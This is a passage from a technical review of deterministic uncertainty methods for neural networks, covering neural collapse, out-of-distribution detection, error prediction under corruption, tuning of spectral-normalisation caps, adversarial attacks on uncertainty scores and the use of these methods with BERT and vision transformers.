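| VGG-16, intermediate layer | 1.00 | 0.95 |

ResNet-18 left little room for improvement in detecting clothing, because the plain network already scored 0.99. VGG-16 is a better test, because its density had been unreliable in the original experiment. Taking the density from an earlier layer fixed the problem without residual connections or retraining. For ambiguous digits, the original softmax did best in both networks, so it seems sensible to keep the original predictions and take only the density from the earlier layer.

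On CIFAR-10, Jimenez and Katzfuss compared the predictions of Wide ResNets on familiar test images, averaged over ten runs. The log loss is the average cross-entropy:

| Network | Accuracy | Log loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 96.0% | 0.150 | 0.023 |
| Spectral normalisation | 96.0% | 0.153 | 0.022 |
| Plain, intermediate layer | 95.8% | 0.136 | 0.005 |

The improvement in calibration is large, but it may come from the Laplace approximation, which the other two networks lacked. Putting the same head on the last layer would have shown how much the choice of layer matters. The paper tests OOD detection only with digits and clothing, so we don't know whether an intermediate layer would match spectral normalisation on a harder pair such as CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

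### When contraction helps

If neural collapse only destroyed information, encouraging it should make detection worse. Haas, Yolland and Rabus found that it can help, in *Inducing Early Neural Collapse in Deep Neural Networks for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022). They modified DDU by dividing each representation z by its length, in both training and prediction:

z ← z / ‖z‖

The representations then all lie on a sphere, and the classifier can separate classes only by direction. This feature normalisation made neural collapse appear up to five times faster. The results for training on CIFAR-10, with 15 runs each, were as follows:

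| Network | Epochs | Accuracy | AUROC, SVHN | Worst run, SVHN | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, DDU | 350 | 93.5% | 0.915 | 0.877 | 0.875 |
| ResNet-18, DDU | 60 | 89.8% | 0.912 | 0.848 | 0.824 |
| ResNet-18, normalised | 60 | 92.7% | 0.938 | 0.924 | 0.881 |
| ResNet-50, DDU | 350 | 93.9% | 0.955 | 0.903 | 0.871 |
| ResNet-50, DDU | 100 | 91.6% | 0.944 | 0.869 | 0.837 |
| ResNet-50, normalised | 100 | 94.1% | 0.945 | 0.927 | 0.894 |

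Feature normalisation mostly matched or beat DDU with less than a third of the training, and it greatly improved the worst runs. It also seemed to make spectral normalisation unnecessary. For ResNet-18 after 60 epochs, the AUROC against SVHN was 0.889 with neither technique, 0.912 with spectral normalisation alone, 0.944 with feature normalisation alone and 0.938 with both.

Haas and colleagues then tested whether collapse itself improves detection. They took 15 networks that had been trained for 50 epochs without feature normalisation and replaced the cross-entropy loss with direct measures of neural collapse. The AUROC rose by an average of 0.038 within two epochs, compared with 0.008 for continued ordinary training, but after five epochs nearly all the networks were getting worse. In ordinary training, detection improved at first as collapse increased, but the two were unrelated from epoch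 150 to 350. Some contraction therefore seems to help, but they found no measure of collapse that directly predicted the AUROC.

A plausible reason for the early benefit is that DDU fits one normal distribution to each class, which works better when classes are compact. The representations of unfamiliar inputs may also separate from those of the familiar classes. *NECO* (Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues, 2024) reports that representations of unfamiliar inputs become increasingly perpendicular to the arrangement of the familiar classes as training proceeds.

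The apparent conflict with Jimenez and Katzfuss may also come from how the two groups measure collapse. Haas and colleagues use

Tr(S_W · S_B⁺) / C

where S_B is the covariance of the class means and S_B⁺ is its pseudoinverse, which counts only the directions in which the class means differ. In the two-number example above, this measure ignores the second number and equals 0.02, which indicates strong collapse, while r is 0.80. A network can thus be collapsed by one measure and varied by the other. Neither paper gives both measures for the same network, so we can't tell whether this happened in the experiments.

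The distinction might explain why CenterLoss, another way of tightening classes, makes OOD detection worse even though feature normalisation helps, as *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports. CenterLoss penalises the distance between each representation and its class centre, so it discourages variation in every direction, including those that don't affect the label. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* found that normalising the class scores instead of the representation can cause feature collapse.

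### Reading the length before normalisation

In 2023, Haas and colleagues said that the connection to neural collapse in their earlier work was unclear and that their new method doesn't need collapse. They focused instead on the length of the representation, which their earlier method had thrown away.

Cross-entropy favours representations of equal length, and the researchers suspect that ordinary networks achieve this by giving every input a representation of similar length. In a ResNet-18 without feature normalisation, the average length was roughly the same for CIFAR-10 images, house numbers, scrambled images and pure noise. When training normalises the representation before the classifier, the loss no longer depends on length, so lengths can vary.

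The gradient is then perpendicular to the representation, because moving along the representation would change only its length. A perpendicular step always makes a vector longer. For example, a step of length 3 from a vector of length 4 produces a vector of length 5. Representations that move a lot during training therefore grow long. Haas and colleagues speculate that these belong to images with common features, because many training examples contribute to the same weight updates. Length would then measure familiarity, though they leave the causal analysis to future work.

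Haas and colleagues still normalise the representation before the classifier, but they use its length before normalisation as the score and treat shorter representations as less familiar. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 60 epochs reached an AUROC of 0.974 against SVHN and 0.887 against CIFAR-100, and a ResNet-50 trained for 100 epochs reached 0.986 and 0.904. All four values are higher than those in the table above for the density of the normalised representations. *T2FNorm* (2024) also credits much of its success to skipping normalisation when scoring. The representation just before normalisation can thus hold a useful signal that normalisation removes, although here the network has to be trained with normalisation first. Haas and colleagues also caution that the benefit depends on the architecture and the data.

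### Does an earlier layer detect better?

Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, give some evidence against moving to an earlier layer. They compared the layers of a VGG-17 network trained on 100 ImageNet classes, using four unfamiliar data sets. More collapsed layers were better at OOD detection (a correlation of 0.77) but worse at OOD generalisation (−0.60), which they measured by training a small new classifier on each layer's outputs to recognise new classes.

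This correlation doesn't rule out the approach of Jimenez and Katzfuss. Early layers are uncollapsed but separate the classes poorly, so the selection rule would reject them too. The two groups disagree only about the last few layers, and a correlation across the whole network doesn't show which of those is best. They also use different scores. Harun and colleagues use energy, which depends on the overall size of the class scores, whereas a density can also reflect variation that doesn't affect the class. A better test would apply the same density head to each late layer and use several difficult unfamiliar sets.

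Harun and colleagues train one network with two representations, so they don't have to choose a single layer. They use the main network for generalisation and add a loss term that pushes its neighbouring representations apart. For detection, they attach a module that encourages collapse. *Don't Collapse Your Features* instead combines features from several layers, using a distance that accounts for their covariance.

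## Does a stronger constraint give better uncertainty estimates?

A stronger constraint doesn't reliably give better uncertainty estimates. It can improve out-of-distribution (OOD) detection on simple images, but the gains mostly disappear on harder ones, and predictions on shifted inputs can get worse. There is also little evidence that it makes a DUM's uncertainty estimates better at predicting the model's errors.

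### Predicting errors as images degrade

Postels and colleagues tested how well the uncertainty estimates of DUMs separate right from wrong predictions under distribution shift. They trained ResNet classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, then tested them on copies of the test images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as fog and motion blur, at five levels of severity. For each kind, they pooled the clean images with the corrupted ones from all five levels and calculated the AUROC for ranking wrong predictions as more uncertain than right ones. They also measured OOD detection.

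The comparison includes DCU, a DUM that trains the network contrastively and then uses the density of the representations, as DDU does. The last two columns are for OOD detection by networks trained on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Errors, CIFAR-10 | Errors, CIFAR-100 | OOD, SVHN | OOD, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.762 | – | – |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.885 | 0.820 |
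| Ensemble of ten | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.937 | 0.758 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.925 | 0.861 |
| DCU | 0.794 | 0.750 | 0.992 | 0.921 |
| MIR | 0.790 | 0.726 | 0.916 | 0.840 |
| PostNet | 0.784 | 0.743 | – | – |
| DUQ | 0.773 | – | 0.843 | 0.766 |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.663 | 0.638 |

Dropout and the ensemble predicted errors best. SNGP was the only deterministic uncertainty method that beat softmax entropy on both data sets, and DDU did much worse.

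The next experiment was on semantic segmentation, where the network labels every pixel. The models were trained on midday scenes from a driving simulator and tested on scenes where the sun gradually sank below the horizon or the rain got heavier. DDU's AUROC fell to 0.467, so its uncertain pixels were slightly more likely to be right than its certain ones. MIR reached 0.744, SNGP 0.853, softmax entropy 0.854 and the ensemble 0.863.

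Postels and colleagues conclude that SNGP consistently outperforms softmax entropy, but in their driving results it did marginally worse on both AUROC and relative lift. Relative lift is computed by sorting predictions from most to least certain and tracking the accuracy of those kept so far. A random order scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. Softmax entropy had the highest relative lift on the driving scenes (0.818), ahead of SNGP (0.813), the ensemble (0.812) and dropout (0.730).

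Ensembles also did well in a more recent comparison with a related family of models, which stack several Gaussian processes. *Evaluating Uncertainty in Deep Gaussian Processes* (van der Lende, Ferrao and Müller-Hof, 2025) compared two such models with ensembles on one regression and one classification task. One of the two models was well calibrated on unshifted data, but the ensembles kept their accuracy and calibration better under shifts in the input features. This is only indirect support, because these models aren't DUMs in the sense used here.

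### Why a good detector can be bad at predicting errors

Suppose that representations are single numbers, with cats clustered around 0 and dogs around 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. A representation at 2 is halfway between the clusters, so the prediction is wrong half the time. At −3, the chance that the representation belongs to a dog is about two in a billion. But the density at 2 is 24 times as high as at −3, so a density score assigns more uncertainty to the nearly certain prediction.

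The same score would detect OOD inputs well, since it would easily flag a bird at −10. Density measures how unusual an input is, whereas the chance of an error depends on where the input lies relative to the decision boundary. Corruptions can make the two diverge more often. Fog, for example, might move every representation away from the training data without moving it closer to another class.

In the experiments, DCU showed the clearest gap between detecting unfamiliar inputs and predicting errors. It detected images of house numbers almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.992, but was barely better than softmax entropy at predicting errors. When it was trained on CIFAR-100, its AUROC for detecting house numbers was 0.978, and it predicted errors less well than softmax entropy.

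DDU illustrates this contrast poorly because it did badly at both tasks. Its AUROC of 0.663 against SVHN is far below the 0.979 that Mukhoti and colleagues reported, which suggests that the implementation explains part of the failure. Postels and colleagues used 100-dimensional representations and a spectral normalisation cap of c = 7, while the original experiments used a Wide ResNet with 640-dimensional representations and c = 3.

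DDU's design is also a partial defence, because it uses softmax entropy to identify ambiguous inputs, and that entropy would be high at 2 in the example above. The results from Postels and colleagues are a good reason to follow their advice not to predict errors from density alone, but they tested only density, not DDU's two scores together.

Postels and colleagues suggest a further explanation, which is that DUMs ignore uncertainty about the network's weights. The distribution of representations depends both on which inputs occur and on which weights the training data support:

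p(z) = ∫ [∫ p(z | x, θ) p(x) dx] q(θ) dθ

where θ stands for the weights and q(θ) is the distribution over them. A DUM keeps one setting of θ, so only the inner integral remains. This may explain why ensembles and dropout did better, since both vary the weights. It can't explain why softmax entropy beat DDU, because an ordinary softmax network has fixed weights too.

### Strength and quality

If limiting distortion improves uncertainty, tightening the limit should help, at least up to a point. Postels and colleagues trained small networks on MNIST with different constraint strengths and rotated the test digits by up to 180 degrees, in steps of 20. They then correlated strength with the relative lift. The Pearson coefficient measures how close a relationship is to a straight line, and the Spearman coefficient compares only rankings:

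| Method | Setting | Stronger constraint | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUQ | Penalty weight λ | Larger λ | −0.83 | −0.83 |
| DDU | Cap c | Smaller c | −0.30 | −0.43 |
| SNGP | Cap c | Smaller c | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| MIR | Reconstruction weight λ | Larger λ | 0.76 | 0.96 |

A stronger gradient penalty in DUQ was associated with worse uncertainty estimates, while a stronger reconstruction term in MIR was associated with better ones.

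The signs of the correlations for SNGP and DDU are ambiguous because the paper doesn't state whether they were calculated using the cap c or the strength of the constraint, which increases as c gets smaller. If they use c, SNGP did better with looser caps and DDU with tighter ones. If they use strength, the reverse is true. The appendix also gives a formula that divides the weights by c, which would make a larger c the stronger constraint, but the figure captions state the opposite. With either reading, SNGP and DDU have opposite signs even though they use the same constraint, so tightening the cap doesn't consistently help.

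Postels and colleagues summarise these results as showing no strong correlation for distance-preserving methods, and they suspect that Euclidean distance means little for images. This summary fits DDU, but −0.83 for DUQ is a strong correlation in the wrong direction. The evidence for SNGP is borderline. Their search grid for c had eleven values, and if the correlations use the same values, a coefficient would have to exceed about 0.6 for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

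The experiment is also an unfavourable test of spectral normalisation. Spectral normalisation needs residual connections to prevent collapse, and the paper doesn't describe any in its networks, which had three fully connected layers of 100 units. The caps tested ranged from 1 to 15, but the theorem about residual blocks could apply only to caps below 1. Finally, a 6 rotated by 180 degrees can look like a 9, and no uncertainty score can be expected to detect the resulting misclassification.

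### Less collapse, worse generalisation

*Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann, 2023) provides a better test because it separates residual connections from spectral normalisation. Charpentier et al. trained DUE and NatPN with three kinds of feature extractor: one without residual connections, one with them, and one with residual connections and spectral normalisation. They averaged the results over five runs.

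On toy data, the constraints worked as intended. The two classes differed only in horizontal position, so the network could separate them without using vertical position. Without residual connections, the network squashed the vertical differences between points. Adding residual connections preserved much more of these differences. Also adding spectral normalisation with a loose cap made little difference, so Charpentier and colleagues credit mainly the residual connections with reducing feature collapse.

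On images, the benefit depended on the difficulty of the task. The full constraint could improve OOD detection for networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but it didn't improve detection significantly on CIFAR-100 or on Camelyon, a set of microscope images used for recognising tumours in tissue. The constraint also worsened OOD generalisation.

For the MNIST networks, the shifted data were coloured digits, made by giving each digit three colour channels and setting one to zero, so a white 7 might become yellow. If the three channels are equal, this moves the image vector by 58% of its length. A lower bound of L1 = 0.5 would force the representation to move by at least half that distance, even though the digit is still a 7.

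A small example shows how this can cause errors. Suppose that the representation has two numbers, shape and colour, and that the last layer computes

score = shape + w · colour

and predicts "7" if the score is positive and "1" otherwise. If colour is always 0 in training, the classification loss has no effect on w, which keeps whatever value it started with, say 0.5. A coloured 1 with a shape value of −1 and a colour value of 3 then gets a score of −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, so the network calls it a 7. An extractor that dropped the colour would give a score of −1 and the right answer, but nothing in its representation would reveal that the colour was new.

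Charpentier and colleagues similarly suggest that keeping features that don't help with the task can introduce spurious correlations. In the small example, colour never varies in training, so there is no correlation to learn, and the error comes from a weight that training left unadjusted. This makes the trade-off less inevitable than it may seem. If a penalty on large weights had reduced w to 0.1, the score would be −0.7, so the network would label the digit correctly and a density score could still flag the colour.

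Part of the conflict also comes from the experiment's design. Charpentier and colleagues used coloured digits both as shifted data that the network should classify correctly and as one of the unfamiliar datasets that it should detect. An extractor that ignores colour classifies these digits well but detects them poorly. Whether the network should flag a coloured 7 as unfamiliar depends on the application.

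The spectral normalisation caps were loose. Researchers used validation data to choose c = 4 for DUE and c = 5 for NatPN, and at these values the residual-block theorem does not guarantee any sensitivity. The results therefore count against spectral normalisation as researchers usually apply it, but they do not show how a network with a real lower bound on sensitivity would perform. In experiments so far, stricter bounds have greatly reduced accuracy on photographs.

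### Why reconstruction failed

Charpentier and colleagues also tried adding a decoder to reconstruct the input, as in MIR. On toy data without residual connections, the representation still collapsed onto a line. Stronger reconstruction helped networks trained on MNIST classify the coloured digits, but it didn't help on harder images or consistently improve OOD detection.

One reason may be that the decoder had an easier task than intended. It received the output of the last residual block, before the pooling layer averaged over positions in the image. The uncertainty head received the representation after pooling, so details could reach the decoder but be lost before the head. The reconstructed CIFAR images also lacked fine detail, which means that the network didn't have to keep everything even in the decoder's input.

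This fits the strong correlation for MIR in Postels and colleagues' experiments, because those networks were also trained on MNIST. Reconstruction seems useful for simple digits, where nearly everything in the image is relevant to the task.

### Choices that can matter more

Other design choices sometimes had large effects. Charpentier and colleagues measured how well NatPN's epistemic score detected five unfamiliar data sets after training on CIFAR-100. The three comparisons in the table use different networks and settings, so only the two values within a row are comparable:

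| Change to NatPN | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|
| More flexible density model in the head | 0.510 | 0.729 |
| Training the extractor together with the head, not just the head | 0.535 | 0.639 |
| Pretraining on ImageNet instead of CIFAR-100 | 0.769 | 0.891 |

These averages include one very easy set, house numbers with every pixel value multiplied by 255, on which nearly every version scored 1.000. The average differences across the other four sets are therefore larger than those in the table.

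The effect of pretraining came from the additional data. NatPN without pretraining had an AUROC of 0.858 and an accuracy of 78.5%, both better than after pretraining on CIFAR-100 itself, although its main training phase was longer. Pretraining on ImageNet raised its accuracy to 84.2%. For DUE, the AUROC was 0.800 without pretraining, 0.817 with CIFAR-100 and 0.902 with ImageNet. However, NatPN's AUROC against photographs of celebrities fell from 0.762 without pretraining to 0.648 with ImageNet.

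Using separate learning rates for the extractor and the head also helped. The learning rate sets how far the weights move in each training step, and in one of the selected settings the head's rate was 500 times the extractor's. A higher rate for the head makes sense when the extractor is pretrained and the head is new, because the head needs training from scratch, while large steps could damage the extractor. With well-chosen rates, DUE improved in both accuracy and uncertainty estimates, while NatPN improved mainly in uncertainty estimates.

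A larger representation generally improved predictions on both familiar and shifted data, especially for NatPN. But one that was too large made training numerically unstable and could worsen OOD detection. NatPN was affected more than DUE because it has to estimate a density across all the representation's dimensions. The effect of representation size is easy to mistake for an effect of the constraint, since a small representation also forces the network to discard information.

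Replacing DUE's kernel with four alternatives made little difference, leaving its average AUROC on CIFAR-100 between 0.757 and 0.762. In their 2026 review, Gillis and Trappenberg still warn that the reliability of DUMs depends on architecture and training choices. They cite Postels and colleagues for this, but the experiments of Charpentier and colleagues support it more directly.

### Choosing the strength without the target data

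The strength of a constraint has to come from somewhere, and tuning it on the unfamiliar inputs used in the final test would make the results look too good. Researchers have used several substitutes, each of which depends on an assumption:

| What researchers optimise | Example | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Detection of a third data set | λ for DUQ on FashionMNIST | Settings that detect one unfamiliar set also detect others |
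| Error detection on validation data | λ for DUQ on CIFAR-10 | Scores that predict mistakes also detect unfamiliar inputs |
| Loss on validation data | λ and c in the comparison by Postels and colleagues | Better predictions on familiar data go with better detection |
| Smallest c without a significant loss of accuracy | c for DUE | A tighter cap helps detection if accuracy stays the same |

An example shows how these rules can disagree. Suppose that x1 separates cats from dogs. It averages −1 for cats and 1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The second feature, x2, has nothing to do with the label and has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The extractor outputs

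(x1, s · x2)

so s sets how much of the irrelevant feature survives. It is also the lower bound L1 for values between 0 and 1. The model predicts the class of the nearest centroid and uses the distance to that centroid as its uncertainty.

With only a few training examples, the centroids will be slightly off. Say that the dogs in the training set happen to have an average x2 of 0.5 and the cats −0.5. The model then predicts "dog" whenever 2·x1 + s²·x2 is positive. For a dog, this sum has mean 2 and variance 1 + s⁴, which gives the accuracies below. The unfamiliar inputs in the third column look like dogs in x1 but have x2 = 5, while those in the last column are all at (5, 0):

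| s | Accuracy | AUROC, unusual x2 | AUROC, unusual x1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% | 0.5 | about 1 |
| 0.5 | 97.4% | about 1 | about 1 |
| 1 | 92.1% | about 1 | about 1 |

Choosing s by validation accuracy gives s = 0, at which the model cannot detect unusual values of x2. Choosing it by error detection gives the same result, because the irrelevant feature mostly adds noise to the distances. A third data set helps only if it includes inputs with an unusual x2, which would rule out s = 0. Inputs with an unusual x1 are easy to detect at every setting, so they provide no reason to keep x2.

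DUE's rule works best in this example, since it would allow a loss of 0.3 percentage points and select s = 0.5. This choice works because a stronger constraint improves detection here. The results of Charpentier and colleagues give little reason to expect the same improvement on CIFAR-100 and Camelyon.

When Postels and colleagues chose the weight of DUQ's gradient penalty by validation loss, they got λ = 0 on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, which removed the penalty. This may explain why DUQ's AUROC against SVHN was only 0.843 in their comparison. The AUROC was 0.927 with λ = 0.5, which van Amersfoort and colleagues chose by error detection, so error detection was the better way to choose λ in that case.

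The length scale ℓ poses a related problem because it has to match the extractor's distances, which can grow under a looser cap. Varying c while keeping ℓ fixed may therefore measure the effect of a poor length scale. Validation data can reveal a length scale that is too short, because familiar inputs then get low similarities, but they are less informative about one that is too long, because the resulting mistakes may occur only on unfamiliar inputs. It is therefore safer to search over c and ℓ together and include a varied third data set.

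Mukhoti and colleagues consider the extra settings in the output layers of DUQ and SNGP a disadvantage. DDU does not require a preset length scale because it estimates the spread of each class from the data, but it still needs a value for c.

More recent work also has to tune DUMs without knowing the shift. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (2025), which includes DUE and SNGP as baselines, runs a grid search on one repetition of the experiment and excludes that repetition from the analysis. This procedure doesn't settle which score the search should optimise.

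### DUMs under attack

Adversarial attacks test a different kind of reliability, because an attacker looks for the worst input instead of a typical one. In *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks*, Zeng, Yue and colleagues (2022) slightly changed unfamiliar images to make a model treat them as familiar. The attacker knows the model's weights and adjusts the pixels in ten small steps to raise the model's confidence in the class it already predicts.

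The researchers measured the share of images that each model rejected, meaning that its confidence was below 0.9. They trained on MNIST and attacked the letters of NotMNIST, then trained on CIFAR-10 and attacked the house numbers of SVHN. The limits in the table are the largest permitted change per pixel:

| Method | NotMNIST, no attack | NotMNIST, limit 0.1 | SVHN, no attack | SVHN, limit 0.016 | SVHN, limit 0.063 |
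|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUQ | 98% | 78% | 100% | 72% | 4% |
| DUE | 69% | 1% | 95% | 81% | 82% |
| SNGP | 80% | 17% | 90% | 2% | 0% |

SNGP failed on both data sets. DUE failed on letters but seemed to resist the attack on house numbers. This robustness is doubtful. Every change allowed under the smaller limit is also allowed under the larger one, so a well-optimised attack can't get weaker as the limit grows. A rejection rate that stays around 80% suggests that the attack's optimisation got stuck.

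The result for DUQ may exaggerate its weakness. Zeng and colleagues rescale outputs that aren't probabilities to add up to 1, so DUQ can no longer give every class a low value. If an image has a kernel value of 0.02 for "dog" and 0.0001 for each of the other nine classes, DUQ's own uncertainty is 0.98. After rescaling, "dog" gets a probability of 0.96 and the model accepts the image.

They also tested ensembles, but with a single-step attack, so those results aren't comparable with the DUM results. The ordinary ensemble's rejection rate even rose above its original level when they allowed larger changes to the house numbers, probably because one large step overshot the target.

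In *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023) attacked DUQ by moving an image's representation towards the nearest centroid. DUQ is an easy target in principle because the same distance determines both its prediction and its uncertainty, so the attacker has only one quantity to change. On a mixture of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images, even small changes made its uncertainty estimates less useful.

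DUQ kept some of its accuracy at larger limits. Ledda and colleagues think this may be because unfamiliar images start out far from every centroid. A simpler explanation is that the attack stopped too early. It took ten steps of 0.001, which can change a pixel by at most about 0.01, while the largest limit was 8/255, or 0.031. The attacks on the other methods took 150 steps of 0.002. Ledda and colleagues conclude that ensembles were the least robust and dropout the most, but the difference in steps makes it hard to place DUQ in this ranking.

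Neither study attacks the same network with and without its constraint, so we can't tell whether smoothness makes an attack harder. In theory it should. Changing each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR image by 0.016 moves the image by a Euclidean distance of 0.89. In a network of ten residual blocks whose corrections each have a Lipschitz constant of at most 0.1, that change can move the representation by at most 2.3. If each block instead has two layers capped at c = 3, the limit is about 9 billion, which is too large to offer any protection.

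## Do these methods work with transformers and large pretrained models?

DUMs can detect unfamiliar inputs when used with transformers, but there is little evidence that they do so by keeping the representation sensitive and smooth. The original experiment with a language model constrained only one layer, and a more recent method constrains only the layers added after a pretrained vision model. Transformers also break the assumptions behind spectral normalisation in new ways.

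### Distances between sentences

A transformer represents its input as a sequence of vectors, one for each token. In text, a token is a word or part of a word. In a photograph, it is usually a small square patch. For example, a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels divided into patches of 16 by 16 pixels becomes 196 tokens.

The bi-Lipschitz condition requires a distance between inputs, and text has no obvious one. If the distance is the number of word edits, "freeze my account" and "unfreeze my account" are only one edit apart, although they are opposite requests. "What's my balance" and "how much money do I have" are equivalent but share no words, so they are six edits apart. The condition then keeps the representations of the opposite requests at most L2 apart and those of the equivalent requests at least 6·L1 apart. If L2/L1 is below 6, the representations of the equivalent requests must be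 further apart than those of the opposite ones.

Because text is discrete, the condition is also too easy to satisfy. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, has a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens, so the number of possible inputs of up to 32 tokens is finite. If no two of them get the same representation, the smallest and largest ratios of representation distance to input distance are valid values for L1 and L2. Any such model is therefore bi-Lipschitz on these inputs, and only the values of the constants are informative.

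One can instead apply the bounds to the vectors the network assigns to tokens, because Euclidean distance is defined between them. The bounds then cover the network's layers, but they are useful only if distances between the token vectors reflect meaning.

### Why standard attention has no upper bound

Attention is the operation that lets tokens influence each other. It replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of vectors called values, one for each token. In the standard version, the weights depend on dot products between a "query" computed from the token being updated and a "key" computed from each token.

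Suppose that each token is a single number, and that its query, key and value all equal that number. The output for the first token is then

Σ_j w_j · x_j, with w_j proportional to exp(x_1 · x_j)

Let the sequence be (x_1, t, −t). When x_1 is 0, every token has a weight of 1/3 and the output is 0. The table shows how far the output moves when x_1 rises to 0.01. The last column uses a different rule, with weights proportional to exp(−(x_1 − x_j)²):

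| t | Dot-product attention | Squared-distance attention |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.014 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.010 |
| 100 | 57.5 | 0.010 |

In dot-product attention, a large t makes the attention weights react more strongly to x_1 and makes any shift in those weights move the average further. For very small changes in x_1, the output moves (1 + 2t²)/3 times as far as x_1 does. Since t can be as large as we like, no L2 works for all inputs. Spectral normalisation of the query, key and value weights doesn't solve this, because all three are 1 in the example and a cap of 1 would leave the layer unchanged.

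Squared-distance attention avoids the problem because tokens far from the query get almost no weight. Its Lipschitz bound requires queries and keys to share the same weights, so that every token matches itself best, and the bound grows with the number of tokens. Guaranteeing sensitivity as well would still require scaling down the attention output until its Lipschitz constant is below 1, as in any residual block.

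Another option is to limit the lengths of the queries and keys, but the values need a limit too. Keeping all queries and keys between −1 and 1 limits how strongly the attention weights respond to the input, but shifting a little weight between the values t and −t still moves the output by an amount proportional to t.

Many transformers limit the size of token vectors with layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of each vector's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. If attention receives only normalised vectors, it has a finite Lipschitz constant. But normalisation can also magnify differences between vectors. For example, dividing by a standard deviation of 0.01 multiplies them by 100. It also gives the vectors z and 10z practically the same output. BERT normalises after adding the skip connection, so the skip connection can't preserve this difference in length.

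### SNGP with BERT

In their 2020 paper, Liu and colleagues tested SNGP on the chatbot requests in CLINC. The data set covers 150 services with 150 sentences each, plus 1,500 requests that match none of them. They fine-tuned the base version of BERT on the in-scope requests only, and averaged the results over ten runs. The AUPR is the area under the precision-recall curve for detecting out-of-scope requests:

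| Method | ECE | AUPR | Time per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 0.024 | 0.757 | 10 ms |
| Spectral normalisation only | 0.037 | 0.733 | 17 ms |
| Gaussian process only | 0.075 | 0.831 | 19 ms |
| Both (SNGP) | 0.014 | 0.880 | 17 ms |
| DUQ | 0.059 | 0.806 | 16 ms |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.021 | 0.799 | 86 ms |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.013 | 0.862 | 84 ms |

SNGP detected out-of-scope requests slightly better than the ensemble and took about a fifth of the time. Its AUROC was 0.969, compared with 0.897 for plain BERT, 0.922 with spectral normalisation alone and 0.941 with the Gaussian process alone. The calibration errors include the out-of-scope requests. None of the 150 labels is correct for these requests, so a model has to lower its confidence on them to score well.

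Spectral normalisation seems to have contributed a lot here, but Liu and colleagues applied it to only one layer, the pooler, with a cap of c = 0.95. The pooler is a dense layer that processes the vector of a special token representing the whole sentence. They did not apply it to the transformer layers because they believed pretraining had already taught BERT to preserve distances, and that more regularisation might harm its predictions and calibration.

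The pooler has no skip connection, so capping its weights makes it smoother but doesn't guarantee any sensitivity. The theorem about residual blocks therefore can't explain why the cap helped. One possible explanation, which the experiment doesn't test, is the pooler's activation function, tanh, which is almost flat for large inputs. If two sentences give a unit inputs of 3 and 6, its outputs differ by only 0.005. If the cap reduces the layer's norm from 3 to 0.95, the inputs become 0.95 and 1.9, and the outputs differ by 0.22. Smaller weights can therefore keep representations further apart.

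The size of the benefit is also uncertain. Spectral normalisation seemed essential in the same paper's image experiments, but most of its benefit disappeared in the journal version, which tuned the Gaussian process on held-out data. Better tuning might also have removed most of the benefit for BERT. Liu and colleagues also trained SNGP for 40 epochs, whereas they list 150 epochs at twice the learning rate for the original BERT model, so differences in training may account for part of the improvement over plain BERT.

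### A Lipschitz-constrained header for vision transformers

Schäfer, Kälber and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture-agnostic Lipschitz-constant Bayesian header and its application to resolve semantically proximal classification*, replaced the classification layer of a small pretrained vision transformer with two new layers. For a representation z, the header computes

W2 · ReLU(W1 · z)

Its weights are random, with learned means and standard deviations. At prediction time, the method draws 50 sets of weights and uses the standard deviation of the resulting class probabilities as its measure of uncertainty. Because it samples weights, it is not a DUM, but it relies on the same argument about distances.

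The researchers divide each layer's weights by an estimate of their spectral norm, applying the same factor to the means and the standard deviations. Each layer then has a norm of about 1, which puts only an upper bound, of about 1, on the header's Lipschitz constant.

Schäfer and colleagues call the full model "bi-Lipschitz-constrained", but they acknowledge that they don't enforce a lower bound. They assume that the pretrained transformer provides one. Even if it did, the header could lose the information the transformer preserved, because it reduces the representation to between four and eight class scores.

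They also argue that the uncertainty tracks the distance from the training data. One reason to doubt this is that the header's formula has no constant terms, so for any fixed weights, multiplying z by 10 multiplies every class score by 10. Suppose "dog" leads "cat" by between 1 and 3 points in all 50 draws, which gives "dog" probabilities from 0.73 to 0.95. For 10z, the lead is between 10 and 30 points and every probability is above 0.9999, so the uncertainty almost disappears as the representation moves far away. The header itself doesn't prevent this failure, although vision transformers usually normalise their final representation, which limits how much its length can vary.

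The experiments mainly concern wrong labels in the training data. They use four small collections of images, covering brain scans, tissue samples, magnetic tiles and steel surfaces, with five runs on each. In the harder setting, the researchers swapped labels between images that looked similar but belonged to different classes. The table shows accuracy on correctly labelled images:

| Model | No wrong labels in training | 15% wrong labels in training |
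|---|---|---|
| Plain vision transformer | 98.5% | 90.5% |
| Bayesian header, no constraint | 97.7% | 90.7% |
| Constrained header | 97.7% | 91.2% |
| Constrained header, five power iterations | 97.5% | 91.3% |
| Plain vision transformer, co-teaching | 97.3% | 92.3% |

The constraint added only about half a percentage point at 15% wrong labels, and the standard deviation across runs and data sets was about 3 points. Co-teaching, in which each of two networks selects the training examples that look most reliable and passes them to the other, helped more and needed no Lipschitz constraint.

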